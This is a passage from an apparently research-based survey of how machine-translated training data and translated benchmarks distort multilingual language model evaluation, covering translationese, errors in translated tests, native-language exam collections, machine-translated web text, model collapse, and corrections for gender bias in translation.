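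Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language on all 2,850 questions, on the sensitive ones and on the neutral ones. Compared with the overall ranking, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. This difference is weaker evidence of a cultural effect than it seems, because the neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them would stay close to the overall ranking whatever their content. The subjects also differ, since 56% of the sensitive questions come from the humanities, compared with 10% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at history and bad at maths would therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions without knowing more about any culture.

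The invented comparison in the table shows how the choice of questions could change which of two Danish models scores higher. In both tests, 72% of the questions are general. The other 28% are about America in the translated test and about Denmark in the native one.

| Accuracy (%) | Trained on translations | Trained on native text |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 70 | 65 |
| Questions about America | 60 | 40 |
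| Questions about Denmark | 30 | 60 |
| Translated test overall | 67 | 58 |
| Native test overall | 59 | 64 |

### Native and translated data on both kinds of test

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, varied both the training data and the tests. They fine-tuned eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. The native data were examples that volunteers wrote from scratch for the Aya project. The translated data were an equal number of the project's English examples, translated with Google Translate or the language model Command R.

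The table averages the scores of the four models with at least 7 billion parameters, and the last column also averages over the two translators.

| Test | Questions | Answer | Native training data | Translated training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (Russian) | Native | Short text | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Native | Multiple choice | 58.0 | 55.5 |
| XQuAD | Translated | Short text | 29.8 | 21.6 |
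| MGSM (school maths) | Translated | Number | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| MMLU | Translated | Multiple choice | 49.2 | 48.3 |

A developer who ran only MGSM and MMLU would have concluded that translated instructions were about as good as native ones. But XQuAD, which is also a translated test, showed the largest gap between them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to XQuAD's format, which requires the model to write out its answer. The gap also appeared when they accepted any output that contained the correct answer, so extra words around the answer don't fully explain it. A translated test can evidently expose some faults of translated data if the model has to write out its answers.

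The results on their open-ended questions fit the circularity argument less well. In each language, two language models graded answers to 50 native questions and 50 translated ones. Native training data had a large advantage only on the translated questions, and only when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. It had no such advantage on the native questions, where local knowledge should have helped most. Because there were so few questions and the judges disagreed, this result is weak evidence either way.

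The researchers then tried to separate the effects of missing local knowledge from those of bad translation. They translated the native Russian and Chinese training examples into English and back, which kept the original content but gave it two rounds of translation errors. On CMMLU, models trained on this data beat models trained on translated English examples in all ten comparisons. On the Russian test, they did better in six of ten. At least in Chinese, the content of the examples seems to have mattered more than the quality of the translation.

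Models scored almost the same on a professionally translated version of MMLU as on a machine-translated one, which is unsurprising because both contain the same American questions.

These gaps also depended on the learning rate. When it was a hundred times lower, native and translated data gave nearly equal scores on TyDi QA and CMMLU. The XQuAD gap also shrank, to less than a point for all four larger models, although Chen and colleagues describe it as persistent. The models had probably changed too little for the training data to matter.

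### The same problem in translation research

Researchers who evaluate translation systems had already encountered a version of this problem. Some of the input in their standard news tests was originally written in the input language, and some had been translated from the output language, as in the French–English tests that Bogoychev and Sennrich split in two. The translated input is easier to translate, and users seldom need it translated back.

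*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) compared how people rated systems from the 2017 and 2018 WMT competitions, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the input was original text and when it was already a translation. Systems got higher ratings on the already-translated input in all 16 language directions, with average differences ranging from 1.7 points for Russian to English to 18.0 for English to Latvian. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) also found inflated ratings, and the effect was larger in directions where even the best systems translated less well.

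The inflation matters most when someone compares a machine with a person. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators. Graham and colleagues split the ratings by original language. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations scored 67.1 and the best system 64.8. On sentences first written in English, the best system scored 73.8 and the human translations 70.0. The claim therefore depended on the easier half of the test, although each half had only about 90 distinct sentences.

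Human raters ranked systems mostly the same way on both halves of the test set, but BLEU rankings could differ greatly. For Turkish to English in 2018, the correlation between systems' BLEU scores on the two halves was only 0.11.

Reference translations cause a related distortion, since BLEU gives higher scores to output in a translator's style. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase the German references for an English-to-German test as much as possible. Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), but BLEU's ranking of 22 systems was closer to human judgment when it used the paraphrases (a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.88). Adding a second set of ordinary references helped less, probably because it shared the first set's style. A second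 translated benchmark may add little to the first for the same reason.

### Errors in translated tests

Translation errors usually lower benchmark scores. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited EU20, a set of five English benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. In HellaSwag, 327 of 10,042 questions had an empty answer option in at least one language, apparently because the options are sentence fragments, which DeepL handled badly. Each language's median estimated translation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 or 0.98 for ARC but only 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag. HellaSwag's texts are longer, which tends to lower these estimates, so the real difference in quality may be smaller.

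The DeepL translations of ARC and MMLU had higher estimated quality than Lai and colleagues' ChatGPT translations in every language compared. Idahl and colleagues used the ChatGPT translations in the benchmark suite on which models pretrained on translated data outscored those pretrained on native data.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much translation errors in EU20 affect models' results. In a French question about morality, "Wrong" had become *Faux*, which means factually false. A Danish science question asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance, and a Slovene maths problem had metres where the English had feet. The researchers had language models mark such errors, then compared eight other models' answers to the same questions in English and in translation.

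Models were about 6 to 8 points less accurate on translated questions with a marked error, after accounting for whether they had answered the English version correctly. GPT-5.2, which agreed most with professional translators, marked an error in 63% of cases, so errors may lower a typical score by about 4 points. This is a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may also be harder to answer in any language.

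Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how the models would have ranked without the errors and found almost the same order. But their formula assumes that an error has the same effect on every model's odds of answering correctly, so it could hardly have produced a different order. It also can't show whether a model trained on translations does better on questions with errors like those in its training data. For example, a French model trained on a translated corpus that used *Faux* for moral wrongs might get the faulty question right, even though the question would puzzle a French reader.

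Errors can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns that gendered adjectives may reveal the answer. For example, a Spanish question might ask how *la doctora* felt after her shift and offer the options *cansada*, *nervioso*, *enfadado* and *aburrido*. Only *cansada* is feminine, so a model can choose it by grammar alone. Such cues resemble the word overlap that affected scores on translated inference tests.

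### Tests written in the language

Native-authored tests avoid most of these problems, but someone has to write or find the questions. In *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) drew on existing exams, including school exams, professional certificates and driving tests, to assemble 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages. About 60% were newly collected, and the rest came from earlier datasets. Software extracted the new questions, and native speakers checked them against the original documents, corrected mistakes and removed questions that needed a picture or table. Running the full test on GPT-4o cost over $1,000, so the researchers also made smaller versions.

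The fairest comparison in INCLUDE was between history exams, because some covered a region's own past and others covered world history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. A translated American history exam would not have shown this weakness in regional history.

The exams have no matching questions across languages, and their difficulty varies. Romanou and colleagues also labelled whole exams as regional or not, so a general question in a regional exam counts as regional.

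*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 91 languages and over 220,000 questions. GPT-5.5 labelled each question separately and translated it into English, so the researchers could check whether a model lacked the knowledge or had trouble with the language. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about a region. With the same questions in English, the difference was about 21 points, so weak command of the local language can't explain the gap.

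Part of the gap follows from the labels, because a fact counted as local when English reference works were unlikely to cover it. GPT-5.5's labels also matched human ones only 76% of the time. Still, the results show that an overall score may be a poor guide to performance in one language. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best model overall but came first in only 55 of the 91 languages, although its losses were statistically clear in just eight.

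Both INCLUDE tests are multiple choice, so they still don't measure how well a model writes. *NorEval* (2025), the Norwegian collection on which Idahl and colleagues' native-data models did better overall, also has models correct grammar, complete idioms, summarise news and rewrite texts. Seven of the nine datasets in an earlier Norwegian collection were uncorrected machine translations.

NorEval took a lot of work to cover one language. It combines 19 existing datasets with five created from scratch. Three native speakers prepared prompts in Bokmål, a paid student adapted them to Nynorsk, and 12 volunteers answered sample questions to provide human scores for five tests. The collection still includes Belebele, a translated reading test, and Norwegian adaptations of English tests, so it isn't purely native.

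### The case for translated tests

A good score on a translated test still shows that a model has learned something. Singh and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the MMLU questions they examined required no culture-specific knowledge. A correct answer to one of these questions is useful to a Maltese speaker regardless of where the model learned it.

Translated tests also allow comparisons between languages. Thellmann and colleagues point out that native collections differ in scope, tasks and construction. If a model scores lower on Persian exams than on Greek ones, the Persian exams may simply be harder. EU20 uses the same questions in 20 languages, which removes that explanation, though translation quality still varies. Its median estimated quality was about 0.87 for German and 0.75 for Latvian, so part of a model's lower score in Latvian could come from the translation.

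This advantage matters much less to a developer deciding whether to train a Danish model on native or translated text. The developer will give both versions of the model the same Danish tests, so the questions don't need to match those in other languages. If the tests were translated from English, their subject matter will tend to favour the version trained on translated text.

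## What happens when machine translations on the web are collected as training data?

A developer who translates a corpus knows it is translated and can add native text to balance it, but machine-translated web pages are seldom labeled. Site owners publish machine translations, and crawlers collect them along with everything else. New models then train on these pages as if people had written them, and some of those models go on to translate more pages.

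This loop could turn a modest bias into a large one, especially in languages with little native text. How much the bias grows depends mostly on how the models decode and how much new native text people write.

### How much of the web is translated?

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated how much web text exists in several languages. They started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The makers of ccMatrix converted sentences into vectors, paired sentences in different languages whose vectors were close, and scored each match.

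Thompson and colleagues went through the sentence pairs from the best match to the worst. If neither sentence had appeared before, the pair started a new group, and if one of them had, the other joined its group. The pairs "hello"–*hola* and "hello"–*olá* therefore make one group with English, Spanish and Portuguese. After removing duplicates and near-duplicates, they had 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

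They then used a quality-estimation model to score a million sentence pairs in each of eight language directions. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences into 20 topics.

| Languages in the group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of all grouped sentences (%) | Estimated quality | "Conversation and opinion" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
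| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7 | 72.7 | 29.9 |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7 | 68.3 | 40.1 |

The groups with three or more languages hold 57.1% of the sentences that have a match in another language. This figure is often misread as the share of the web that is machine-translated, but it leaves out sentences without a match, which make up most of the web in large languages. Only 9.4% of the unique English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones had any translation. The groups also include originals. If each group of three or more languages has one, about 820 million of the 3.6 billion sentences in these groups aren't translations.

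Estimated translation quality was 6.2 points lower in groups of matching sentences that covered eight or more languages than in groups that covered two. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign of machine translation. That is plausible, since few people would pay translators for poor work in eight languages, but the way they built the groups may explain some of the difference. A sentence only has to match one member to be included in a group, so large groups may contain more sentences that don't quite match each other.

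The quality test covered only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the evidence for smaller languages is less direct. Sentences in the ten languages with the least data belonged to sets of translations covering 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of the whole web in low-resource languages. But they could calculate the translated share for only 54 of the 90 languages, and the other 36 are the smallest.

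The change in topics suggests where the text comes from. Thompson and colleagues searched online for 100 of the "conversation and opinion" sentences from highly multi-way parallel groups. Most came from articles that take little expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation, so the researchers suspect that people write these articles in English and machine-translate them in bulk to earn advertising money. They describe this check as limited.

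If they are right, web text in small languages is skewed toward different domains than an educational corpus like TransWebEdu, because advertising businesses pick whatever is cheap to produce. A model trained on either gets translation errors, but one trained on the web text would also get worse source text.

These figures are based on ccMatrix, which dates from 2021, so the web pages behind them predate ChatGPT. Thompson and colleagues note that much of the translation on those pages is probably very poor by modern standards. Newer systems make bulk translation easier, so the machine-translated share of the web may well have grown since. They also make fewer errors, so low quality is now a less reliable sign of machine translation.

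### Wikipedia in a small language

According to Thompson and colleagues, developers often repeat Wikipedia several times in a model's training data because they consider it high-quality text, and the repetition also gives extra weight to any machine translations in it.

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers. Wikimedia's Language Committee has accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. The reasons given in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* are that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, that most articles were short or unintelligible, and that contributors had added machine-generated text that was frequently nonsense. They used experimental Greenlandic translators at first and later tools such as Google Translate. According to *Greenland*, by the research institute Eurac Research, MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that people who didn't speak the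 language had filled much of the site with machine-generated text.

So little other Greenlandic text is online that a translation system may have been trained on pages that earlier systems produced. Closing the site prevents new pages of this kind but doesn't remove the old ones from existing datasets.

Large languages have a related problem. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. One draft translation cited a specific page of a book for the origins of a French noble family, but Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, found that the page doesn't mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs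 based on unrelated material.

Wikipedia's editors let the project continue under new rules. They will block any of its translators who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification and then adds more such content. They may also delete a blocked translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's president, acknowledged the errors and said that translators must now have a second language model compare each draft with its source, in addition to human review.

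Some of these translations were into English, the language with the most native text. Their errors are harder to spot than the nonsense in Greenlandic, because a false citation can appear in a fluent sentence.

### Several rounds of amplification

In the earlier example of *empezar* and *comenzar*, 70% of the native sentences used *empezar*, and a system that always picked the more likely verb used only *empezar*. Suppose a second system trains on that output and translates new English text, and its translations are then used to train a third. The table shows the percentage of *empezar* in the training data for four versions of this loop.

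| Training data | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest translations | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half newest translations, half native text | 70 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| The original native text, plus an equal batch of translations each round | 70 | 85 | 90 | 92.5 | 97 |
| Only the newest translations, but context settles 80% of the choices | 70 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

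The first two versions reach their final level after one round. Each new system still writes *empezar* every time, so only fresh native text keeps *comenzar* in the data.

In the third version, nobody deletes anything, but *comenzar*'s share of the text still shrinks. Its uses in the original text remain while the total grows, so its share after *n* rounds is 30% divided by (*n* + 1). Keeping the old native text isn't enough to stop the decline here, and people have to keep adding new native text.

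In the last version, which is closest to ordinary translation, the common form gains share only in the first round. Its share then stays at 76%, because each batch of English contains new sentences that require the rarer form. In practice the share might rise slowly, because a system trained on fewer examples of the rarer form may start to fail to use it even where the context requires it.

*ForTIFAI* (2025) describes the same effect of greedy and beam search in language models that train on one another's output.

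Sampling keeps the shares level on average, but rare forms can still vanish by chance. If a form occurs once per thousand sentences, the probability that a sample of 1,000 sentences doesn't contain it is:

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model trained only on that sample has no examples of the form to learn from. If it gives the form no probability, no later model in the chain can bring it back. When every round draws 1,000 sentences from the latest model, the probability that the form has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. With a million sentences per round, the form would appear about a thousand times, so losing it in one round would be practically impossible. Chance loss is therefore a serious danger only for very rare forms or very small corpora, whereas always choosing the most likely output can eliminate forms from a corpus of any size.

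### Model collapse and the reply to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made this kind of decline widely known as model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. They show that if each model learns only from a fixed number of examples generated by the one before, the chain must eventually produce the same outcome every time.

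To test this on a language model, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 using beam search, and trained the next model on the continuations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. Without any original data, later models' performance worsened by 20 to 28 perplexity points. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every round. In one example without original data, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

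This experiment resembles translation in that the prompts always came from the original text. But a translation has to match its source much more closely than a continuation has to follow its prompt, so even the crudest quality check would catch a translation system that turned church towers into jackrabbits.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new data rarely replace old data in practice. Old web pages mostly remain available, so datasets grow. The researchers trained chains of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model's stories either replaced the previous dataset or were added to it. Replacing the data made each generation worse at predicting the original stories. When the data accumulated, later models did as well as the first or better.

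The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the researchers ran a control with equally large datasets of only synthetic stories. Models trained on these still got worse, though more slowly, so both the original stories and the amount of text mattered.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *c* is the first model's error, the error after *n* models is:

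replacing data: c × n

accumulating data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below 1.65c

After ten models, the squared error is 10*c* in the first case and about 1.55*c* in the second. In the second case, the *i*th batch makes up 1/*i* of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise adds only *c*/*i*² to the squared error.

Later work broadly supports the reply. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which keeping the original data put a limit on the error. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated real and synthetic data still end up worse than models trained on real data alone. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major features but not details such as glasses.

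Their results may also not apply to beam search, because they generated all their synthetic data by sampling and left deterministic decoding to future work. In the *empezar* example, sampling would keep the common form near 70% as translations accumulated, while always choosing the likelier verb would take it to 97% after nine rounds. In their own experiments, sampling at a lower temperature made models get worse faster when data were replaced.

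### When does feedback amplify a bias?

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a loop that fits translation better. The inputs always come from the same source, and the models supply only the answers. In each round, people add *m* new examples of their own and the latest model adds *k*. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if no model exaggerates a pattern in its training data by more than δ, the total exaggeration can never exceed:

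δ × (m + k) / m

A loop that has settled down shows why. Let *s* be the machine-made share of the data, and *d* the amount by which the data already exaggerate the human pattern. A model trained on them adds δ, so its output exaggerates by *d* + δ. Since that output makes up a share *s* of the data, and the human examples exaggerate nothing:

d = s(d + δ), so d + δ = δ / (1 − s)

Suppose each model makes masculine forms 2 percentage points more common than they are in its training data. If half of the new text is machine-translated, the total exaggeration levels off at 4 points. At 80%, it levels off at 10 points, and at 95% it could reach 40. The same translation system may therefore do little damage in French and a great deal in a language where hardly anyone writes online.

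The experiments show how much depends on δ. In one, Taori and Hashimoto took the photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used to measure gender bias, and chose activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models labelled four-fifths of the new photographs, and 95% when they labelled half. Most of the increase came from the first model, much as in the *empezar* example, and the loop added the rest. For activities done mostly by men, the share labelled as men rose.

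In a milder case, models sorted pictures, half of them of dogs, into categories. Over 90 rounds, the share they labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, even when models labelled 80% of the new pictures. The models' accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

Taori and Hashimoto also compared decoding methods by having GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, complete sentences, again with 80% of the new data machine-made. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with a form of sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search result exceeded the limit they had estimated from the first model. The mathematics still holds, but a developer can't safely estimate δ from one model and assume later ones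 will be no worse.

### Which assumptions fit translation?

A translation system gets new source sentences in every round, so its output can't drift as freely as the output of a language model trained on its own stories. Taori and Hashimoto's mathematics is the better guide here, provided three conditions hold.

Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that the mix of subjects in the inputs does not stay the same, because sentences translated into many languages are much more often chatty advice than sentences translated into one. If language models write more of the English source text, that mix could shift further, and each new English page might resemble the last one more closely.

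The limit on exaggeration also depends on human writers continuing to contribute. Danish newspapers publish every day, but Greenlandic Wikipedia had one or two Greenlandic contributors in twenty years. As the human-written share approaches zero, the limit rises without bound and no longer restrains the exaggeration.

Finally, δ has to be small, which is more likely with sampling than with beam search. Web pages don't show which method produced a translation, but much of the older translated text probably comes from beam search.

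Unlike a translation system, a language model pretrained on web translations writes without a source sentence to constrain it. If people publish its output, the loop becomes more like the one Shumailov and colleagues studied. *Losing our Tail, Again* applies the idea of model collapse to translation and points out that the French plural *présidentes* vanished in the 2021 experiment on European Parliament text. The word disappeared after a single round of translation, so a model trained only on the output would never have seen it. The paper concedes that researchers with a more practical outlook might see some of this loss of variety as useful standardisation, though French speakers still need *présidentes* to describe a group of women presidents.

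Text can also degrade without any retraining when someone translates a page that is already a translation. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) finds that such chains of translation distort information. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate process from model collapse, because the model never changes, and notes that the variety of the sentences can increase. Varied wording therefore does not guarantee that the facts are still accurate.

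### Experiments that repeat the training

Recent experiments with repeated training show improvement as well as decline. *Self-Vocabularizing Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2025) trained translation models repeatedly on their own output. BLEU scores generally rose and the entropy (unpredictability) of the output fell, until both levelled off. This resembles the picture-sorting result, where better scores hid a narrower range of outputs. BLEU scores don't distinguish between losing noise and losing valid alternative translations.

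Repeated back-translation also reaches a limit. In one experiment, *TopXGen* used the model being trained as its own back-translator. The first round improved translation in both directions, but less than back-translations from NLLB did. The gains soon stopped, largely because the model's English did not improve. A stronger language model wrote the other side of each sentence pair, and this outside supply of text kept the training loop from collapsing.

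Weak models can fail much faster. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) reports two ways pure back-translation fails when a model starts with little ability in a language. The model may copy its input, and if it does this in both directions, every sentence comes back from the round trip unchanged and training has nothing to correct. Or it may ignore its input and write plausible sentences about something else. Mixing in random sentence pairs helped, because even unrelated pairs show the model which language to write, but with too many, the model began to ignore the source. The final mix was 98% back-translations and 2% random pairs.

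The longest of these chains doesn't involve translation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter language models on their own output for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. Compositionality, or how regularly a language builds the meanings of phrases from their parts, rose at first and then fell. Selecting text by how well it served a task prevented the fall, but selecting at random did not. A developer who stopped after the first few generations could have concluded that the loop was improving the language.

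## Which corrections work, and at what cost?

Developers can correct a translated dataset at any stage, from choosing the source text to mixing the translations with native text. Corrections for gender errors have some of the clearest results. In small models, filtering and adding a little native text have also recovered most of the performance lost to translation on standard tasks. Missing topics are harder to fix, because filters and better translators can't add what the source corpus lacks.

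### Choosing the source text

*Get away with less* tests a way to choose which English sentences to translate when a developer can't afford many. A parser counts features of each sentence, such as verbs, clauses and names. Principal component analysis, a statistical method for condensing many measurements into a few, then combines these counts with the sentence's length and perplexity to give a complexity score. Long sentences with several verbs score high.

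The researchers sorted 1.85 million English–Hindi pairs into four groups by this score and trained 325 translation models on different selections. Models trained mostly on the most complex group did best, and the pattern held in four more languages. The table gives chrF++ scores.

| From English to | Full dataset | Best selection | Size of selection (% of full dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 53.1 | 53.8 | 44 |
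| Odia | 45.0 | 46.6 | 14 |
| Nepali | 45.1 | 46.9 | 49 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 55.7 | 56.7 | 64 |
| German | 53.9 | 58.2 | 40 |

These figures probably overstate the benefit. When the complex group ran out, the researchers topped up the selection with back-translated pairs but added none to the full datasets. In the German selection, 3.1 million of the 8.3 million pairs were back-translated. Back-translation often raises scores by itself, so a fairer test would add the same pairs to a random selection.

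A selection of 800,000 complex Hindi pairs has 57% fewer sentences than the full dataset but only 29% fewer English tokens, because the selected sentences are longer. Still, picking the longest sentences or those with the most verbs worked less well, so the score measures more than length.

The score doesn't measure subject matter, so it can't correct domain skew. Using it may make the register more formal, since "Call me tonight" scores low and a 72-token report of a ministry praising its researchers scores high. A developer could instead set quotas for subjects such as sport, shopping and family life. But quotas can't supply text about Danish birth registration if no English page in the collection explains it.

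### Changing how the translator works

Wang and colleagues translated single sentences. Translating whole passages instead lets the system use context, such as the "She" that reveals the doctor's gender. But language models may omit or invent content in longer texts. *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce these errors.

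Longer inputs can also make translation worse overall. In *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), three annotators per language rated health texts translated into four African languages, and generally preferred those translated one sentence at a time to those translated in longer passages. One fine-tuned version of a model did better on single sentences and another did better on passages, so the right choice depends on the system as well as the language.

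Sampling reduces the exaggeration that beam search adds. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment, beam search sometimes replaced "she" or "her" with a male pronoun but never did the reverse, and it was consistently worse than sampling at rare words. But sampling is less accurate, and it nearly doubled NLLB's error score in Marmonier and colleagues' test. It also preserves any preference in the model's probabilities. If a pipeline samples each sentence separately, the same doctor might be a woman in one sentence and a man in the next.

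Where the source leaves gender open, a system can produce both masculine and feminine translations. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train ordinary translation models to do this without extra components or slower translation. The method was designed for apps in which a user picks the right version. A pretraining pipeline has no such user, so the developer would have to choose at random, preferably once per person in each document, and decide what share of doctors, for example, should be women.

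Prompting a language model for both masculine and feminine forms was unreliable in an early test. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* reports that when ChatGPT was asked for every gendered Italian version of 50 English sentences, it got 16 completely right. It left out valid versions for half the sentences, and every missing version contained a feminine form. For one sentence, it offered alternatives in which "mother" became "father", "brother" or "sister".

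### Gender-filtered self-training

Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, started from an imbalance in translation data. Only 0.5% to 1.9% of their English training sentences referred specifically to women, compared with 2.4% to 4.9% for men. They used the translation model's own correct output to add more examples:

1. They trained an initial model on ordinary sentence pairs.
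2. From untranslated English, they selected sentences with a feminine pronoun and no masculine pronouns or words such as "brother". They selected masculine sentences in the same way.
3. They translated both sets with the initial model.
4. A grammar tool removed every translation in the feminine set that contained a masculine form, and vice versa.
5. They cut the masculine set to the size of the feminine one, added both to the original data and trained a new model.

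The table gives accuracy on WinoMT (the test with job titles and pronouns) and BLEU on ordinary text. The last column is the share of selected feminine sentences that remained after step 4.

| From English to | Correct gender, before (%) | Correct gender, after (%) | BLEU, before | BLEU, after | Kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5 | 85.4 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 23.8 |
| French | 66.2 | 71.0 | 40.5 | 40.2 | 3.6 |
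| Hebrew | 47.5 | 48.6 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 1.6 |
| Italian | 38.8 | 50.0 | 34.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 |
| Russian | 34.1 | 39.0 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 10.2 |

Average accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.8%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen translations raised it only to 52.7%, so the improvement came from the selection and balancing. People who checked 100 translations per language also found large improvements in German (79% to 93%) and Italian (50% to 65%), but no real change in Russian (80% to 79%). The first Russian model had scored only 34% on the automatic test, so that test may not be very reliable for Russian.

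The method discards a lot of good text. In a sample of the German translations, the filter let through no gender errors but wrongly rejected about nine in ten sentences. For example, it removed "She had her share of sorrows that money could not comfort" because *Anteil*, the German for "share", is a masculine noun. Such losses are acceptable when untranslated English is plentiful, but the method also needs a grammar tool for the target language and an initial model that gets gender right fairly often.

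Adding equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences doesn't balance the whole dataset, because the original pairs still favour men. In Italian, the gap between the model's gender accuracy for men and for women fell only from 51 to 41 points. Adding only feminine sentences reduced the gap to 25 points, but overall accuracy was slightly lower. In Hebrew and Russian, the balanced additions didn't narrow the gap.

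A different approach changes the training procedure. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) trained a second network to predict gender from the translation model's internal representation of a sentence, and penalised the translation model for making that prediction easier. The gap between the translation model's scores for men and women fell from 18.8 to 2.7 points in French and from 27.5 to 2.4 in German. But the German model's advantage on stereotypical roles grew from 1.5 to 7.3 points, and a Czech trial with about a tenth of the data had problems with translation quality.

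### Filtering the translations

Developers usually train quality-estimation models on past human ratings, so the models can learn biases unrelated to accuracy. Most of the metrics in *Watching the Watchers* marked down feminine forms and scored gendered wording above gender-neutral wording. The study shows that such biases can affect which translations a filter keeps.

The damage depends on how strict the filter is. Suppose women are 30% of the doctors in a set of correct translations. If the filter passes 90% of the sentences about men and 86% of those about women, the share of women falls only to 29%. If the developer keeps only the best-scoring text, so that 20% of the sentences about men and 14% of those about women pass, the share falls to 23%.

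The choice of metric also affects how much data a filter removes. *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation* applied several filters to 20,000 synthetic examples. At the stricter of two settings, filtering by COMET, a learned quality score, kept 19,526 examples, while filtering by BLEU kept 15,139. A developer who reports only that a dataset passed a quality filter therefore reveals very little about it.

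Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese*, used a filter that takes less compute and doesn't need the source text. They trained a small language model (28 million parameters) on native web text and used it to measure the perplexity of each translated document. They discarded the documents that the small model predicted poorly and pretrained new models on the rest.

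The scores below come from *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data* (2024), an earlier version of the study. The researchers used IndicTrans2 to translate English web pages into Hindi and Gujarati, then trained models with 85 million parameters for Hindi and 28 million for Gujarati. The understanding tests covered inference and classification, such as sorting news and reviews. The generation tests included writing headlines and summaries. The researchers continued training some models on native text equal to about a tenth of the original training data.

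| Pretraining text | Hindi, understanding | Hindi, generation | Gujarati, understanding | Gujarati, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77.6 | 32.0 | 80.0 | 15.5 |
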